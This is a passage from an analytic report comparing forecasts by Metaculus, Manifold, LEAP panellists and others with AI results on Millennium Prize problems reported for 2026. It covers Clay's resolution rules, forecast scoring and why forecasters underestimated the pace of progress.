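| 29 October 2025 | 17% | 18% | 62% | 16 |
| 14 December 2025 | 3% | 13% | 56% | 19 |
| 18 April 2026 | Not shown | 29% | 60% | 24 |
| Early June 2026 | 0% | 21% | Not shown | 31 |

The chance for "before 2027" on Manifold fell from 18% to 13% after the October retraction and the dispute over problem 124. The fall seems to reflect a correction to the forecast for 2025 rather than disappointment, because traders became more optimistic about 2026 over the same period. In October they gave 17% to the last two months of 2025, which was far too high, and only one further percentage point to the whole of 2026. By December they gave 3% to what remained of 2025 and ten percentage points to 2026.

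The Manifold market's rise to 29% in April is consistent with the successes of early 2026. It came even though the market's creator had tightened the rules in March, so that a proof relying on human work less than three months old might not count as AI's own. However, the market had 24 traders, so a few people could have moved the price.

The fall to 21% in June, recorded by CoinRithm, a site that republishes market prices, came after the unit distance result. That conjecture isn't on the list, so the result could not settle the market. With seven fewer weeks left, the price would have fallen from 29% to about 24% anyway if the chance of a solution had been the same every week. Even so, the most impressive AI proof up to that point had not made traders more hopeful about the rest of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 129, in July.

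## How the forecasts compared with the results of 2026

Between July and November 2026, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, proved the Riemann hypothesis and completed half of the Yang–Mills problem. A year earlier, Metaculus forecasters had expected the next solution to a Millennium problem in 2031 and an answer to the Riemann hypothesis in 2059. Those errors are very large if a correct proof counts as a solution, but smaller if the Clay Mathematics Institute must first recognise the proof.

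### What AI solved and how much people helped

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps, which are formulas that send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if a map uses only polynomials and its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and that by the next morning the result had been verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Kevin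 Buzzard, who works on Lean, was delighted, but he told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate proof of 150 pages.

Seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The official statement contains four claims, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. A and B are that smooth flows always stay smooth, while C and D are that a flow can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof of C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes it form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

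OpenAI's staff steered the search. They had separate groups of agents work on the claims that would prove smoothness and the claims that would disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. These decisions mattered, though OpenAI's account doesn't mention a mathematical idea from a person. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) treats the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

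The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

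On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, writing that he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that also found no errors. The proof is therefore about as certain as a proof can be, but no account has been found of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

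Solving the Yang–Mills problem requires constructing a quantum theory of the required kind and proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction in October. According to MathWorld, a group under the physicist David Gross examined it and reported in November that it satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard set of conditions for such theories. The mass gap is still unproven, so the Millennium problem remains unsolved.

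### The errors in years

In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the next solution to a Millennium problem was September 2031, with quartiles of October 2028 and February 2036. The Navier–Stokes solution came five years before the median and two years before the lower quartile. The median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years after the actual solution. The same page gave May 2052 for Yang–Mills and September 2072 for P versus NP. It must also have had a date for Navier–Stokes, but that date isn't visible in the stored copy, which groups it under "3 others".

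The forecast's lower quartile was October 2028, meaning that forecasters gave a 25% chance of a solution in the 34 months up to then. If that probability is spread evenly over those months, it suggests a chance of roughly 7% before 8 September 2026. Laplace's rule, applied to the six open problems, gives about 5% for the same period. The forecasters therefore thought a solution in that period was only slightly more likely than the historical rate implied.

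Events given a 7% chance do sometimes happen. The Riemann forecast is harder to excuse, although it came from 21 people at most. Its date falls between 2056 and 2073, the two estimates that Metaculus's 2021 essay derived from the record of human mathematicians, so these forecasters seem to have expected hardly any help from AI on this problem. Traders on Manifold also thought it especially hard. In February 2026, about ten traders on *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* gave the Riemann hypothesis a 58% chance of being among the last three, against 17% for Navier–Stokes, which they were right to expect early. Metaculus forecasters did much better on whether the hypothesis is true, which they gave a 92% chance, than on when someone would prove it.

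No Metaculus forecast from 2026 has been found for any of these questions. A copy of Metaculus question 28536 stored in June 2026 shows only 17 forecasters, so it is an old version. Other sites provide limited evidence from April 2026. Octagon AI, which summarises market odds, reported chances of 17% for a solution before 2029, 33% before 2030 and 57% before 2035, but did not name the markets. Traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 3%, and were right only because Alpöge works for a company other than OpenAI.

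### Which results count

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 11 September 2026 the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled and said it would follow these rules when evaluating the solution and assigning credit. According to MathWorld, the institute still listed Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as "active" in late November. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

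No journal publication of either proof has turned up, and publication may take longer for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge had not shared a formal paper when he announced the proof, which he said was more than 250,000 pages long. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove, so readers have to trust the Lean code for those.

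Because the full resolution criteria of the Metaculus questions are missing, two readings of "solved" are possible.

| Question | If a correct proof is enough | If Clay must recognise the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4923: Will AI solve the next problem? | Yes | Open until September 2028 at the earliest |
| 236: Will anyone solve another problem before 2028? | Yes | No |
| When will the next solution come? | September 2026 | September 2028 at the earliest |

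The dates in the last column assume that OpenAI's September release counts as publication. If a journal has to publish the proof first, the dates would be later. The Poincaré conjecture took about seven years from Perelman's preprints to the prize, and the same delay here would move the date to 2033, two years after the September 2031 forecast.

If Navier–Stokes counts as the next problem, Question 4923 should resolve Yes on either reading because AI agents produced that proof. The resolution would be more debatable if Clay recognised the Riemann hypothesis first, because Alpöge and Claude worked on it together.

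Question 28536 requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so neither the September announcement nor a Lean check can resolve it. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof, Metaculus will have to decide whether the agents were operating independently, since people grouped them, redirected them and gave them each other's results. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a qualifying proof before 2030 at 26.8%, so such a proof would be a mild surprise.

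No page found so far shows whether Metaculus has resolved the three questions. Question 236 was still awaiting resolution in the January 2025 copy from Metaculus.

### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. If question 4923 resolves Yes, a 38% forecast scores (1 − 0.38)² = 0.384. For question 236, the last forecast of 58% would score 0.176 if the answer is Yes and 0.336 if it is No, so the question's wording alone could determine whether that forecast scores better or worse than 50%.

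Metaculus also uses a baseline score, on which higher is better. When a binary question resolves Yes, a forecast with probability p scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p), which gives 100 for a forecast of 100%, 0 for 50% and about −40 for 38%. The site averages this score over the time a question is open, so somebody who forecast 38% throughout would score about −40. The crowd's score would depend on its forecasts since August 2020, nearly all of which are missing.

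A single bad score is weak evidence about calibration, which is whether events happen as often as forecasts imply. A Yes is only about twice as likely under a forecast of 80% as under one of 38%. Even with 25 independent questions at 38%, chance alone would typically shift the share of Yes answers by about ten percentage points. The Millennium questions are not independent, because most of them depend on the same rapid improvement in AI.

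### How other forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of more than 330 experts on AI, economics and policy, together with 60 superforecasters, people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 it asked them for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI", and the Clay Mathematics Institute would have to recognise the solution. The question therefore allows more human help than Metaculus's but has a stricter requirement for recognition.

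Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed that Clay's two-year wait made a recognised solution by 2027 almost impossible, and gave it a 2% chance. The median expert gave it 10%. Some experts had probably missed the rule or read "solved" in its everyday sense. Mayland will almost certainly score better than the median expert for 2027, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

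Manifold's question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* allowed people to prompt the AI but not to add mathematical insights, and it required a peer-reviewed paper or acceptance by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Todd reports the results of a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and gives his own forecast.

| Forecasters | Date | Event | Forecast |
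|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | AI finds the whole proof; journal or Clay accepts it | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, question 28536 | August 2025 | AI works independently; journal publishes | 26.8% before 2030 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists; Clay recognises | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
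| Dan Mayland | 2025 | Same as LEAP | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | Not given | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |

The researchers' median was 28 years too late if a correct proof is enough. The forecasts for 2030 are still open, and the ones that depend on Clay could fail even though the mathematics is done. The differences between the forecasts are also not very informative. In July 2025 Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029, while the other market gave 31% under almost the same conditions. A gap of 24 points can last on a site where a few dozen people trade play money, because hardly anyone gains much by closing it.

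### Why the forecasts were too late

Although the Metaculus crowds were small and inactive, more forecasters or more active ones would probably not have changed the dates much. The LEAP panel was larger and its members had just made their forecasts, but it still gave a chance of only about 20% for 2030. The survey of AI researchers was larger again and far more pessimistic.

Extrapolation from the human solving rate explains more. A commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* used it to estimate a 9% chance of a solution before 2030, while the market stood at 39%. Mayland started from an even slower rate, pointing out that the problems were on average about 100 years old, much older than the prize, and that people had solved one of the seven. This reasoning assumes that the effort on a problem stays roughly constant, which was no longer true with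 AI. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes search would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time, but no earlier attempt had put so much work into a few days.

The historical rate can't explain everything, because most forecasters expected AI to speed things up. Metaculus gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem, and Mayland went to 40% for 2030. They didn't go higher because they doubted whether success on benchmarks would lead to new ideas. When his interviewer asked whether benchmarks were a useful guide, Mayland replied: "The honest answer here is I don't know." He thought the hardest FrontierMath problems were somewhat closer to the Millennium problems than the Olympiad was, but that the Millennium problems needed deep thought over very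 long periods. Todd had expected a similar gap and names two further mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low benchmark scores too literally. Such scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The doubt about new ideas was reasonable, and evidence still supported it as late as the summer of 2026. Buzzard made his remark about 150-page proofs in July. In August, Scientific American reported that a team at Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and that the model had quickly given up. Alpöge and Claude had a proof three months later.

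Mayland gave most weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland considered whether this was hype and decided to take it fairly seriously. Hassabis's estimate of the date was right to within a few months, although OpenAI solved the problem rather than Google DeepMind. Todd's review found the same pattern elsewhere, with AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic and almost everyone else expecting slower progress than occurred. An outsider could have given such statements more weight in 2025, but could not have known about the model that solved the problem, because OpenAI did not begin training it until 28 August 2026, eight days before its agents finished the proof.
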